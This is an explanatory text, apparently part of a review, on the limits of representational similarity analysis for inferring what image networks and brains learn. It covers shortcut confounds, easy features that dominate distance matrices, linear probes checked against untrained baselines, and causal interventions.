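Bo and colleagues also checked which measures reflect differences in behaviour. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and compared the classifiers' answers and errors. The similarities between networks' representations were then correlated with the similarities in their behaviour, with these results:

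| Measure | Correlation with similarity in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

RSA therefore reflects behaviour better than the flexible measures do, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Because the behaviour came from linear classifiers, the ranking might differ for networks that use their activations differently.

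RSA did best when Wu and colleagues tested how well measures separate families of trained networks, such as convolutional networks and transformers. Its separation score (d′) was 3.95, compared with 3.59 for soft matching (which pairs up individual units), 3.03 for Procrustes and 2.02 for linear predictivity. In a related study, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), linear CKA reached 3.91. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes networks from one family should resemble each other, although networks from different families may learn similar representations. A measure with a high d′ is sensitive to differences between families, but those differences may not matter for the task.

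The flexible measures can still help explain why an RDM changed. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two networks can have high linear similarity without having similar distance matrices. If fine-tuning changes the RDM but the pretrained layer still predicts the fine-tuned activations well, the task may have mainly changed the strength of existing features.

Including untrained networks can make similarity measures seem to agree more than they do. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) compared RSA, CKA and Procrustes on 27 representations, including pretrained models, one of them trained on music, and sound features computed without learning. All three measures ranked the 27 similarly, but agreement fell markedly when the study removed the controls, leaving 16. Much of the original agreement came from the large gap between trained models and controls. A researcher who wants to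 know whether fine-tuning changed a pretrained network should therefore check that the measures agree when comparing the network before and after fine-tuning, because it is much easier for them to agree that both versions differ from an untrained network.

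## When the matrix shows categories the network does not use

An RDM gives the distance between each pair of images, but not the property that separates them. Two layers that respond to completely different properties can therefore have the same RDM, even if one does not respond to the category.

For example, suppose the image set has two dogs on green grass and two trucks on grey roads. Layer A has one unit, which outputs 1 for a dog and 0 for a truck. Layer B also has one unit, but it outputs 1 for a green background and 0 for a grey one. In both layers, the distance is 0 between the dogs, 0 between the trucks and 1 between any dog and any truck, so both match the same/different matrix perfectly. A control RDM for background cannot be used to distinguish the layers, as with the earlier photographs of animals on grass and vehicles on roads.

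The difference appears when the set has one image of each object on each background:

| Pair of images | Label RDM | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on green, dog on grey | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck on green, truck on grey | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog on green, truck on green | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog on grey, truck on grey | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog on green, truck on grey | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on grey, truck on green | 1 | 1 | 1 |

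Layer A still correlates with the label RDM at 1, while layer B's correlation falls to −0.5.

Training can easily produce a layer like layer B, because the network can use any property that predicts the labels. If nearly all the dogs in the training images are on grass, the network may learn to recognise grass. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

### The mimic effect and the modulation effect

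In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) investigated how far such coincidences can make different systems look alike. In their simplest example, two numbers describe each object, and two systems with known formulas process it. In the distance-based system, the similarity of two objects is *e*^(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the straight-line distance between their points and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the angle-based system, similarity is the cosine of the angle between the points, measured from the origin. These transformations are very different, because the distance-based system corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions, while the angle-based one moves every point onto a circle of radius 1.

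Each dataset has 100 objects in two clusters of 50. The last two columns compare the centres of the clusters:

| Dataset | Cluster centres | Straight-line distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (birds and bicycles) | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| B (dogs and airplanes) | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 |

In dataset A, the clusters are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin. Both systems therefore separate birds from bicycles, and their similarity matrices correlate strongly. Dujmović and colleagues call this the mimic effect, in which two systems that respond to different properties have similar matrices because those properties vary together in the images.

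In dataset B, the centres are just as far apart but lie in the same direction. The distance-based system still separates the clusters but the angle-based one barely does, so the correlation between their matrices is low. This is the modulation effect, in which the similarity of two systems depends on the images even though the systems themselves stay the same.

### Networks that classify by a single pixel

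Dujmović and colleagues chose those formulas and clusters to produce the effects, so the example proves only that the effects are possible. They next tried real networks, starting with a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They recorded the responses of its last convolutional layer to 100 test images per category and took the median distance between each pair of categories, which gave a 10 by 10 matrix.

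They then assigned each category a position in the picture and changed the pixel at that position in all of the category's images. An algorithm chose the ten positions by trying random placements and comparing the distances between the positions with the distances in the network's matrix. It kept placements with a Spearman correlation above 0.70 and adjusted them in small steps until the correlation exceeded 0.90. If the network placed cats near dogs and far from trucks, the cat pixel would tend to be near the dog pixel and far from the truck pixel. The algorithm also searched for placements with near-zero and negative correlations.

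For each kind of placement, the researchers made ten versions of the dataset and trained VGG-16 networks on them. They compared these networks with the normal network, which had never trained on the pixels:

| Pixel placement in training | Accuracy with pixel | Accuracy without pixel | Similarity to normal network with pixel | Similarity without pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the normal network's distances | Perfect | About chance (10%) | Near ceiling | Low |
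| Unrelated to them | Perfect | About chance | Much lower | Low |
| Negatively correlated with them | Perfect | About chance | Much lower | Low |

All the networks trained with the pixels relied on them completely, while the normally trained network was equally accurate with and without them. But when the placement matched and the pixels were present, the RDMs of the two kinds of network were about as similar as those of two normally trained networks.

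Only one of the three placements produced high similarity. If the layers had been alike and only the final classifiers had differed, the other two should have produced it as well.

The result depends on the layer roughly preserving the distances between pixel positions. The choice of test images may also have contributed. CIFAR-10 photographs vary so much within a category that Dujmović and colleagues scored only the five images in each category closest to that category's average activation pattern. The effect might be weaker for a random sample.

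### The same test with monkey and human brains

Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. The monkeys had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories, including animals, boats, faces and tables. With so few images, the networks struggled to learn from a single pixel, so the researchers used a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels. They trained these networks from random weights on 2,432 of the images, so that features learned from ImageNet could not explain a match.

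When the patch positions followed the distances in the monkeys' matrix, the networks matched the monkey data as well as a normal ImageNet network fine-tuned on the unaltered images. Without the patch, their accuracy was around chance. Other placements gave a significantly lower match. An 8 by 8 matrix has only 28 distances, which makes a close match easier to engineer, but the full matrices for all 3,200 images gave qualitatively similar results.

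A real confound is unlikely to match a brain's distances so precisely. The last experiment therefore used only the natural hierarchy of the categories. Its 910 images showed human and animal faces, human and animal bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The researchers placed the pixels by hand. Pixels for animate categories were closer to each other than to pixels for inanimate ones, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. The researchers made five such arrangements, trained networks on 818 images and tested them on the other 92, for which human brain scans existed.

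The networks with hierarchical placement matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on the unaltered photographs did. With random placement, the match was significantly lower. This dependence on hierarchical placement makes accidental matches more plausible, because many properties follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles an airplane, so a system that uses only one of these properties could match a system that uses another.

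Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether such confounds explain any published result. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that the datasets researchers use probably contain these confounds.

Malhotra and Bowers (2024) provide some direct evidence in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*. They used the same monkey recordings, in which each object appeared on several random backgrounds. They fitted a linear regression to predict the neurons' responses from a network's activations, then tested it on 168 pairs of images. When the network received the object on a different background from the one the monkey had seen, the explained variance fell by more than half in all four networks. The backgrounds had therefore contributed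 much of the apparent match in object recognition. However, the study tested regression, not RSA, and some of the neurons may also respond to backgrounds, in which case part of the lost match was a real similarity.

### Similar geometry without a similar mechanism

One reply is that RSA compares geometries, so a high score for two systems with different mechanisms is not an error. Dujmović and colleagues largely accept this, but they object to inferring that systems with similar RDMs extract the same features from images or process them in the same way. As Grujičić also argues, RSA leaves the mechanism underdetermined, because which mechanisms count as shared depends on the similarity measure.

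The disagreement is partly about what "representation" means. On one philosophical view, a representation's content depends on its relation to things in the world, so a layer that responds to grass does not represent dogs. On another, called holism, representations get their meaning from their relations to each other, so two systems with the same distances represent the images alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the modulation effect is still a problem for holists, because the similarity they report can disappear with a new set of images.

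*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) identifies conditions under which the stronger inference is safer. It analyses deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinearity and are simple enough to study mathematically. Many sets of weights compute the same function. If nothing else constrains the weights, the correlation between two networks' matrices can drift unpredictably, whether or not the networks compute the same function. The correlation becomes stable only when constraints on the weights force each function to have a single geometry. Even then, the matrices of two networks that compute the same function under different constraints match imperfectly.

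### What this implies for label matches

Dujmović and colleagues compared networks with other networks and with brains, not with label RDMs. Although they recommend comparing RDMs with matrices built from explicit hypotheses, and a label RDM is such a matrix, their results suggest that a match with a label RDM can mislead in the same way.

A same/different matrix should be easier to match by accident than a brain's matrix, because each category only needs a different pixel position, whereas mimicking the brain data also required suitable distances between the pixels. A layer that encoded only this position would put all the dogs at one point and all the trucks at another, giving it the highest possible rank correlation with the labels. The networks with unrelated placements would therefore probably show ten clean dark squares too, as long as the test images contained the pixels.

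The checks from earlier sections would not expose this shortcut. The permutation test would be significant, as it would be for a layer that responds only to backgrounds. Only the task-trained network would have learned to use the pixel, so a researcher could easily conclude that training had taught it the categories.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (Mayo, 2026) discusses the general principle that agreement between data and a claim is poor evidence if the method had practically no chance of revealing that the claim was false. When all the images contain the shortcut, a label match is poor evidence that the network learned the category, because the score would also be high if it had learned the shortcut instead.

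### Why statistical corrections may fail

Cross-validation checks a result on images left out of the analysis. This exposes patterns that arose by chance in one sample, but a confound is usually present in every sample. If all the dogs in a dataset are on grass, the dogs in the held-out images are on grass too.

A related problem affects models of human behaviour. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tests whether the vision model that best fits a set of odd-one-out judgements is the one that generated them. Even with millions of judgements, the analysis identified the right model less than 80% of the time. The study adjusted each model to the data, which an ordinary label match does not do, but it shows that a model can predict new data accurately and still be the wrong explanation.

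Confound regression, like partial correlation, subtracts what a control RDM explains, so the researcher has to know what to control for. Cui and colleagues could correct for pixel similarity because they had identified it as the confound and could calculate it from the images. They assumed its effect was linear and found that more complicated curves barely improved the fit.

A pixel-similarity control would almost certainly miss the diagnostic pixel, though. One pixel is less than a thousandth of a 32 by 32 picture, so it hardly changes the pixel distance between two images, even if it determines the network's answer. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can completely remove unknown confounds from complex images. They recommend more varied image sets and experiments that change one property at a time.

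### Images in which the cues conflict

A cue-conflict image combines a property of one category with a different property of another, as in the photograph of a dog on a grey road. In an experiment of this type by Bowers and colleagues, described by Mayo, people and networks learned categories that depended on how an object's parts were arranged. When the experimenters put one part below another instead of above it, people changed their answers but the networks did not, because the networks had learned only which parts were present.

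A mug shaped like a cow looks like an animal but is an inanimate object. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they viewed lookalike objects of this kind. The early responses were very similar to those for real animals, and signs that the objects were inanimate were later and weaker. Feedforward convolutional networks do not show this bias. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, could produce it only by training networks on lookalike objects. Ordinary photographs of animals and mugs would not have revealed the difference, since both brains and networks can tell them apart.

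The best-known conflict is between shape and texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images with the shape of one category and the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet often classified these images by texture, while people more often classified them by shape. The experiment shows which cue determines the classification when the two conflict, but not how much a network depends on each cue in ordinary photographs.

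Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much networks depend on each visual cue by weakening one cue at a time and recording the loss of accuracy. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a larger loss may only mean that weakening that cue damaged the images more.

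Jiang and colleagues therefore measured the damage separately. They calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, using image features that did not come from the tested networks. The damage is 1 − *J*(altered)/*J*(original), so it is 0.25 if *J* falls from 2 to 1.5. They blurred 800 photographs in 16 categories to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape. Three other measures of damage gave broadly similar trends. But blurring also removes fine details of shape, so the result may not hold for other ways of weakening texture or shape.

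For RSA, the researcher can make two label RDMs for the same cue-conflict images, one for the shape's category and one for the texture's, and compare each layer with both. The researcher also needs the network's answers, because a layer could match the shape labels even though shape does not determine the answer. Jiang and colleagues note that middle layers may still encode shape when the output follows texture.

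### Removing the suspected cue

If the researcher suspects a particular shortcut, they can remove it from the test images and compute the RDM again. To remove the background, for example, they could replace every scene with the same plain grey. If the dark squares disappear, the network's grouping probably depended on the scenes. If they remain, the network must be using something else, which could be the object or another shortcut.

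Removing the cue can also disrupt the layer because the images look unfamiliar. To check for this, the researcher can make an equally large change that leaves the cue intact, such as giving every dog a different patch of grass. The researcher can also compare the results with those from a network trained with varied backgrounds, whose label match should remain after the cue is removed.

Klabunde and colleagues describe a test that does not require naming the cue in advance. Researchers generated artificial images that produced the same activations in one network as the original photographs did. These images did not have to contain all the properties that occur together in photographs. When a second network was shown the artificial images, its similarity to the first dropped drastically. The two networks had been using different properties, and the original photographs could not reveal this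 because those properties occurred together in them.

### Removing the category direction

The researcher can also change the activations instead of the images. Suppose the average activation pattern is (4, 2) for dogs and (1, 6) for trucks. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the direction from trucks to dogs is *w* = (0.6, −0.8). The midpoint between the averages is *m* = (2.5, 4). For an image with pattern *x*, the formula

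*x*′ = *x* − ((*x* − *m*) · *w*)*w*

removes its position along this direction. A dog at (5, 2) is 3.1 units from the midpoint along *w*, so its new pattern is (3.14, 4.48). The researcher then runs the remaining layers and compares any change in the answers with the effect of moving the patterns equally far in random directions.

If removing the direction leaves the network's answers unchanged, the network did not need it, although it may have used another direction that carried the same information. If dogs and trucks become hard to distinguish, later layers use the direction, but it could still represent grass. In layer B, for example, the direction from trucks to dogs is also the direction from grey to green, and removing it would eliminate every correct answer. The researcher therefore also needs cue-conflict images to find out what the direction represents.

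### Structure that comes from the dataset

Some critics of activation analysis object more broadly that activations are transformed images, so they can contain patterns from the dataset that the network never uses, even as a shortcut.

For example, a small network might receive two numbers, *x* and *y*, copy them into a hidden layer and output their sum. Half the items in the dataset are near (0, 1) and half are near (1, 0). These groups are about 1.4 units apart, so the hidden layer's RDM has two dark squares. But both groups produce nearly the same output, because their sums are all about 1. Photographs contain far more regularities than a network of limited size can use, so the critics expect many unused patterns in real activations.

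Defenders reply that experiments like the one above can identify unused patterns, and that researchers already perform them routinely. Critics answer that such an experiment can show that a direction affects the output, but not that the network divides up the activations in that way. This objection matters less for a label match, where the researcher chooses the category and only asks whether the network uses it. Defenders also point out that a layer's activations contain everything the later layers need, which makes them a sensible place to start.

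Another solution is to account for what later layers do with the activations. In the small network, the output weights are 1 and 1, so the weighted sum of the activations is about 1 for every item, and an RDM of these sums has no squares. In an image network, the researcher can similarly replace the activations in the layer before the classifier with the category scores calculated from them. If dogs and trucks form squares in the layer's RDM but not in the RDM of the scores, the classifier ignores most of the difference between them.

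It is harder to tell whether the network uses a grouping in an earlier layer, because a unit's effect on the output depends on which later ReLUs an image activates. Finding the same squares in the matrices of several successive layers does not show that the network uses the grouping, because an unused grouping can persist until the final layer if each layer only rotates the patterns it receives.

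## When the network has learned the categories but the matrix hides them

A weak match between the distance matrix and the category labels is poor evidence that a network has failed to learn a category. The distance between two activation patterns adds up all their differences, so the property that changes the activations most also dominates the matrix. A network can classify perfectly using a property that barely affects the distances.

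### One strong property can hide another

Suppose a layer has two units, and the images show cups and bowls that are either red or blue. The first unit outputs √10 (about 3.16) for red and 0 for blue. The second outputs 1 for a cup and 0 for a bowl. A difference in colour therefore adds 10 to the squared distance between two images, and a difference in kind adds 1:

| Pair of images | Squared distance | Cup/bowl label RDM |
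|---|---|---|
| Same colour, same kind | 0 | 0 |
| Same colour, different kind | 1 | 1 |
| Different colour, same kind | 10 | 0 |
| Different colour, different kind | 11 | 1 |

In a large set with equal numbers of all four combinations, each row covers about a quarter of the pairs. An entry that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time has a variance of 1/4, so the squared distances have a variance of (10² + 1²)/4 = 101/4. Their covariance with the cup/bowl label RDM is 1/4. The Pearson correlation is therefore

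(1/4) / (√(101/4) · √(1/4)) = 1/√101 ≈ 0.10.

The correlation with a red/blue label RDM is 10/√101, or 0.995. Yet a linear probe can tell every cup from every bowl using only the second unit and a threshold of 0.5, and so can the network's own classifier.

Colour accounts for ten times as much variance as kind in the activations but a hundred times as much in the squared distances, so the matrix exaggerates the imbalance between them.

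With 100 images, 25 of each combination, a permutation test would still find the cup/bowl match significant. The low score does not mean that the network barely distinguishes cups from bowls.

Rank correlations help a little. Spearman's rho is 0.45 here because ranking ignores the size of the gap between 1 and 10. But this improvement depends on every red object having exactly the same activation. If shades of red and blue changed the squared distances by several units, a difference in kind would hardly affect the ranks, and Spearman's rho would fall too.

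### Easy and hard features in one network

Trained networks develop this imbalance without anyone building it in. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small fully connected networks to output two features of a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Changing any one of those four inputs changes the answer, so no single input helps predict it. The two features were independent, and the network had a separate output for each.

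By the end of training, the networks classified both features perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then used linear regression to measure how much of the total variance in the last layer before the outputs each feature explained on its own. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that discusses the results for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%. This is the same ten-to-one ratio as in the cups and bowls. If the remaining variance were spread thinly over many directions, the layer's match with the hard feature's labels would also be about 0.10.

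The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance it accounted for kept growing long afterwards. Much of this growth happened while the networks were learning the hard feature.

Learning order explains part of the gap. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since the networks learn it first anyway. When the researchers trained on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

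A second cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Each way uses different intermediate steps, which account for variance in the activations that the regression does not attribute to the feature. To include these steps, the researchers predicted the activations from all 16 combinations of the four inputs. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together, but it disappeared in those that had learned the hard one first. This correction requires a list of every input pattern relevant to the feature, which nobody has for a category such as "dog".

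Rare features also explained less variance than common ones. This is partly arithmetic, because a feature present in 10% of inputs has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present in half of them. Deeper networks had larger gaps between easy and hard features. However, with moderate dropout and certain training algorithms, such as Adam, the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one in fully trained networks.

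### Colour, texture and shape

The property that an image network represents most strongly depends on the architecture and on what else is in the image. Lampinen and colleagues made synthetic images of single objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained networks to report all three properties. At the final pooling layer, colour explained the most variance in plain convolutional networks, while shape explained the most in residual networks, whose blocks add their input back to their output. Yet both types of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest, so the difficulty of a feature does not always predict how strongly a layer represents it. In both, the imbalance was weaker in the layer just before the outputs.

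A researcher who scored the pooling layers against shape labels could therefore conclude that the residual network had learned shape much better than the plain one, even though both could classify objects by shape.

The pattern changed when each image contained three objects. The networks had to identify the properties of one object and determine whether the other two matched in colour, texture or shape. In both architectures, the single object's properties now explained more variance than the harder matching judgements, and colour and texture explained more than shape. To find out why the residual networks had switched, the researchers changed one thing at a time. Reducing the ten labels per property to two only weakened the preference for shape, but adding two objects for the network to ignore reversed it.

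These results come from small networks and artificial pictures. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of residual networks trained on ImageNet that found broadly compatible patterns, in which simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and affect the network's decisions more.

### Comparisons between networks inherit the imbalance

If easy features dominate the distances, two networks can look alike because they share an easy feature, even if they do different tasks. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on 25 pairs of features of varying difficulty, with five copies for each pair, and compared the networks' distance matrices. Two networks that both computed hard features could each be more similar to a network that computed only easy ones than to each other. The results were similar with Euclidean and cosine distances, and with Pearson and Spearman correlations.

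In 2020, *What shapes feature representations?* had already described a network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature. Its matrix closely resembled that of a network trained only on the easy feature. The gap mentioned earlier between the paper's shape and texture networks was 0.62 against 0.41, measured as the correlation between copies. Two untrained networks also reached 0.62, so agreement between copies is a poor measure of how much they have learned.

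This also affects the noise ceiling for a group of training runs, which measures the structure they share. The runs can all learn the same hard feature and still represent it in incompatible ways. Lampinen and colleagues describe networks trained on several hard features that resembled networks trained on several easy features more than they resembled one another. The networks trained on easy features could not do the hard tasks, but their similarity to the networks trained on hard features would have exceeded a ceiling based on agreement among those networks.

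### One function, many matrices

A researcher can change a network's matrix without changing its outputs. In a network with ReLUs, multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. If the researcher does this to the cup/bowl unit with the number 10, the difference between a cup and a bowl adds 100 to the squared distance instead of 1, and the match with the cup/bowl labels rises from 0.10 to 0.995.

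*Not all solutions are created equal* gives an extreme example of this freedom. The study trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, and at first its similarity matrix reflected the ten digits. An algorithm then changed the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, displayed as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same label for every training image.

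Ordinary training does not produce elephants, and the study's mathematics suggests why. In the two-layer linear networks it analyses, the hidden layer must reflect the task if the network is to resist noise in its weights, but not if it only has to perform well on new data or resist noise in its inputs. Large activations amplify errors in a layer's outgoing weights, and large outgoing weights amplify errors in its incoming weights. In the simplest case, a unit with activation *a* and outgoing weight *w* must contribute *aw* = 1 to the output, and the expected error from noise in the weights grows with *a*² + *w*². This sum is 2 if both are 1, but 100.01 if *a* is 0.1 and *w* is 10. Training methods that favour small weights may have a similar effect, but Lampinen and colleagues still found an imbalance between easy and hard features in networks trained in standard ways.

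Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as their example of the most extreme separation between activity and function. This method lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, which the holder of the key could decrypt to get the corresponding step of the original calculation. The intermediate values are designed to be unreadable without the key, so the distances between them need not show the categories at all, even though the final answer is correct. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such inefficiency may be one reason why brains and trained networks use simpler formats.

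They also ask whether "bias" is the right word for what they found in trained networks, because the features do require different computations and the differences in variance have real effects. For example, they affect how large a disturbance it takes to change an answer. They reply that the word still describes the conclusions researchers draw, because common methods treat variance as a measure of importance. This seems right for a label match. A score of 0.10 accurately describes the distances between cups and bowls, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of learning.

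### When similarity does imply similar function

A stricter definition of similarity makes it possible to infer function from representation. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. In practice, they test whether each layer's activations can be reconstructed from the other's through a permitted kind of transformation, such as a rotation. The score is the share of variance explained in the worse of the two directions.

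Two layers that meet this definition can support the same answers on any task that depends only on the input. But two layers can also support the same answers on a particular task without meeting the definition, because they can differ in information the task doesn't need. In the XOR networks described earlier, for example, each network merges two inputs that the other keeps apart, so neither can reconstruct the other's activations.

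Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. They trained a small connecting layer to convert one network's activations into input for the other's remaining layers, then measured how much of the original accuracy remained. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the probability of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy. Many pairs with low scores also kept their accuracy.

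The single-pixel networks do not contradict this, because their matrices resembled a normal network's only on images that contained the pixels, and both networks also classified those images well. A high RSA score is also a weaker condition than mutual reconstruction, since two layers can have similar distances between categories even if neither could reconstruct the other's response to an individual photograph. RSA scores closely followed the reconstruction score in the study's fully connected networks, but Almudévar and Ortega treat RSA only as an empirical stand-in and did not test this relationship in convolutional networks.

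### Linear probes and the untrained baseline

If the distance matrix matches the category labels only weakly, the researcher should first try a linear probe. A probe can find a category that contributes little to the distances, because fitting can give a large weight to a weakly active unit. The researcher must test the probe on images left out of the fitting, because it can memorise almost any labels when the layer has more units than there are images.

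A successful probe does not show that training produced the information. *What shapes feature representations?* fitted probes to the upper layers of untrained networks, using images that varied independently in colour, shape and texture. In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, probes identified colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. When the images showed large letters built out of small ones, probes on the same layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance.

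Training on one property made it more readable, unless its readability was already at the maximum. The other properties became less readable but stayed above chance. When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. The less favoured property was sometimes less readable than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label.

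The researcher should therefore fit the same kind of probe to the same layer of an untrained network. If accuracy is 93% before training and 95% after, the probe provides almost no evidence of learning. If accuracy rises from 50%, which is chance for two equally common categories, to 95%, training has made the categories readable. A probe could already read Lampinen and colleagues' easy feature with at least 98% accuracy before training.

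Colour and kind should also vary independently in the images used to fit the probe. If most of the cups in those images are red, the probe may learn to detect red. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a layer that contained both their easy and their hard feature, using labels that the two features predicted equally well. The better the features predicted the labels, the more the classifiers relied on the easy one.

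A layer can contain information that a linear probe fails to recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure from language models more accurately than comparable linear ones. But success with a very flexible probe is weak evidence about the layer, as explained in the first section.

### Bringing a hidden category into the matrix

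A researcher who wants to know how the layer arranges the categories, and not only whether they are readable, has to reduce the influence of the dominant property. If that property is known, the partial correlation from the scoring section can do this. For the cups and bowls, the correlation with the cup/bowl labels after controlling for colour is

0.0995 / √(1 − 0.995²) ≈ 1,

because colour and kind together explain the distances completely. In a real layer, other differences would remain and keep the value below 1. The same calculation that removes a confound can thus reveal a category that a stronger property was hiding.

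When the dominant property is unknown, the researcher can remove the directions in which the activations vary most and recompute the distances. Lampinen and colleagues found that keeping only the top two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. The hard feature needed at least four components. Removing the top components harmed the easy feature first.

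The number of components to remove is difficult to choose because it depends on how many easy features there are. With one easy feature, the hard feature appeared in the third component. Each additional easy feature moved it down by one component, so with four easy features it appeared in the sixth. Giving every component equal weight would not solve the problem either. The two-output network can use at most two directions of its last layer, so equal weighting would mostly amplify directions that do not affect its answers.

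In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) split the similarity matrix into separate dimensions. Each image gets a non-negative score on each dimension. A lion might score highly on "animate". Multiplying two images' scores on each dimension and adding up the products gives approximately their similarity. The researcher then uses separate data to choose the dimension that best fits a category, and tests the category against that dimension instead of the whole matrix.

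In simulations with four independent properties, this method detected each of them at noise levels where ordinary RSA failed. RSA did worst with properties that contributed little variance. However, the simulations added random noise to the similarities, and a network in evaluation mode has no such noise. Its categories are hard to detect because other properties also affect the similarities, so the improvement may be larger or smaller than in the simulations.

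Reweighting the units is more direct. Storrs and colleagues' networks, for instance, matched the brain much better after refitting than they did on raw distances. *Contravariance Theory* argues that raw RSA is sensitive to irrelevant differences, such as how features are scaled or duplicated, and that correcting for them can reveal a shared core relevant to the task. But if a researcher chooses the weights to match the labels, a high label match is partly a result of that choice. In the cup and bowl layer, a large enough weight on the second unit produces almost any score. The reweighted matrix needs testing on new images, with the same procedure applied to an untrained network. Even then, it describes what the layer could support, not its original distances.

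*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes comparing two systems with a measure that uses only the dimensions relevant to a classification task. In its simulations, shared variation that was irrelevant to the task soon overwhelmed the RSA score but did not affect the new measure. The new measure requires the researcher to specify the task first.

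### Why a successful probe does not show use

The researcher fits the probe, so its success depends on what the activations contain, not on how later layers use them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, notes that a layer may carry information left over from earlier processing.

In small networks trained on an easy and a hard feature, *What shapes feature representations?* found that probes could read the easy feature fairly accurately even when it was unrelated to the labels and the network did not rely on it. Probes read the hard feature reliably only when separate tests showed that the network was using it. A successful probe may therefore be stronger evidence that a network uses a feature if probes cannot already read that feature from an untrained network, but it is still not proof.

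Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested information and use side by side in a vision transformer that counted black shapes with perfect accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps a separate activation pattern for each, plus a summary pattern that the final classifier reads. The researchers fitted probes for the total count and also copied patterns from one image's run into another's:

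| Pattern | Probe for the count | Effect of copying it from another image |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch, middle layers | Weak | Can change the answer |
| Object patch, final layers | Over 90% accurate | None |
| Summary, middle layers | About 90% accurate | None |
| Summary, final layers | About 90% accurate or higher | Changes the answer |

In one test, Huang and Chang gave the network an image of a single square and replaced the square's middle-layer pattern with that of the same square in an image that also contained a rectangle. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, although a probe could not read the count accurately from such patterns. In later layers, the object patches contained the count, but the network no longer passed it on to the summary. Huang and Chang found similar results in 20 pairs of images. They studied only one network and call their account of how the count moves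 through it preliminary.

### Flipping one feature at a time

An intervention can show whether a weakly represented feature affects the output. In one of their two-feature networks, Lampinen and colleagues calculated each feature's direction from the difference between average patterns, as in the example of dogs and trucks, but moved the activations along that direction instead of removing it. Moving them along the easy feature's direction reversed every answer about that feature and changed none about the hard one. Moving them along the hard feature's direction likewise reversed only the answers about the hard feature, unless the change was extremely large.

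Reversing the hard feature took a smaller change. In the cup and bowl layer, turning a bowl into a cup requires moving the pattern by a distance of 1, compared with 3.16 for turning blue into red. A feature that barely shows in the matrix can therefore be easier to disturb than one that shows clearly.

The intervention must remove or reverse all of the targeted information and leave the rest unchanged. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes these two requirements. It also describes earlier work that removed the information a probe had found and measured the effect on behaviour. In that work, a probe's accuracy in reading a property did not reliably indicate how much the task depended on it.

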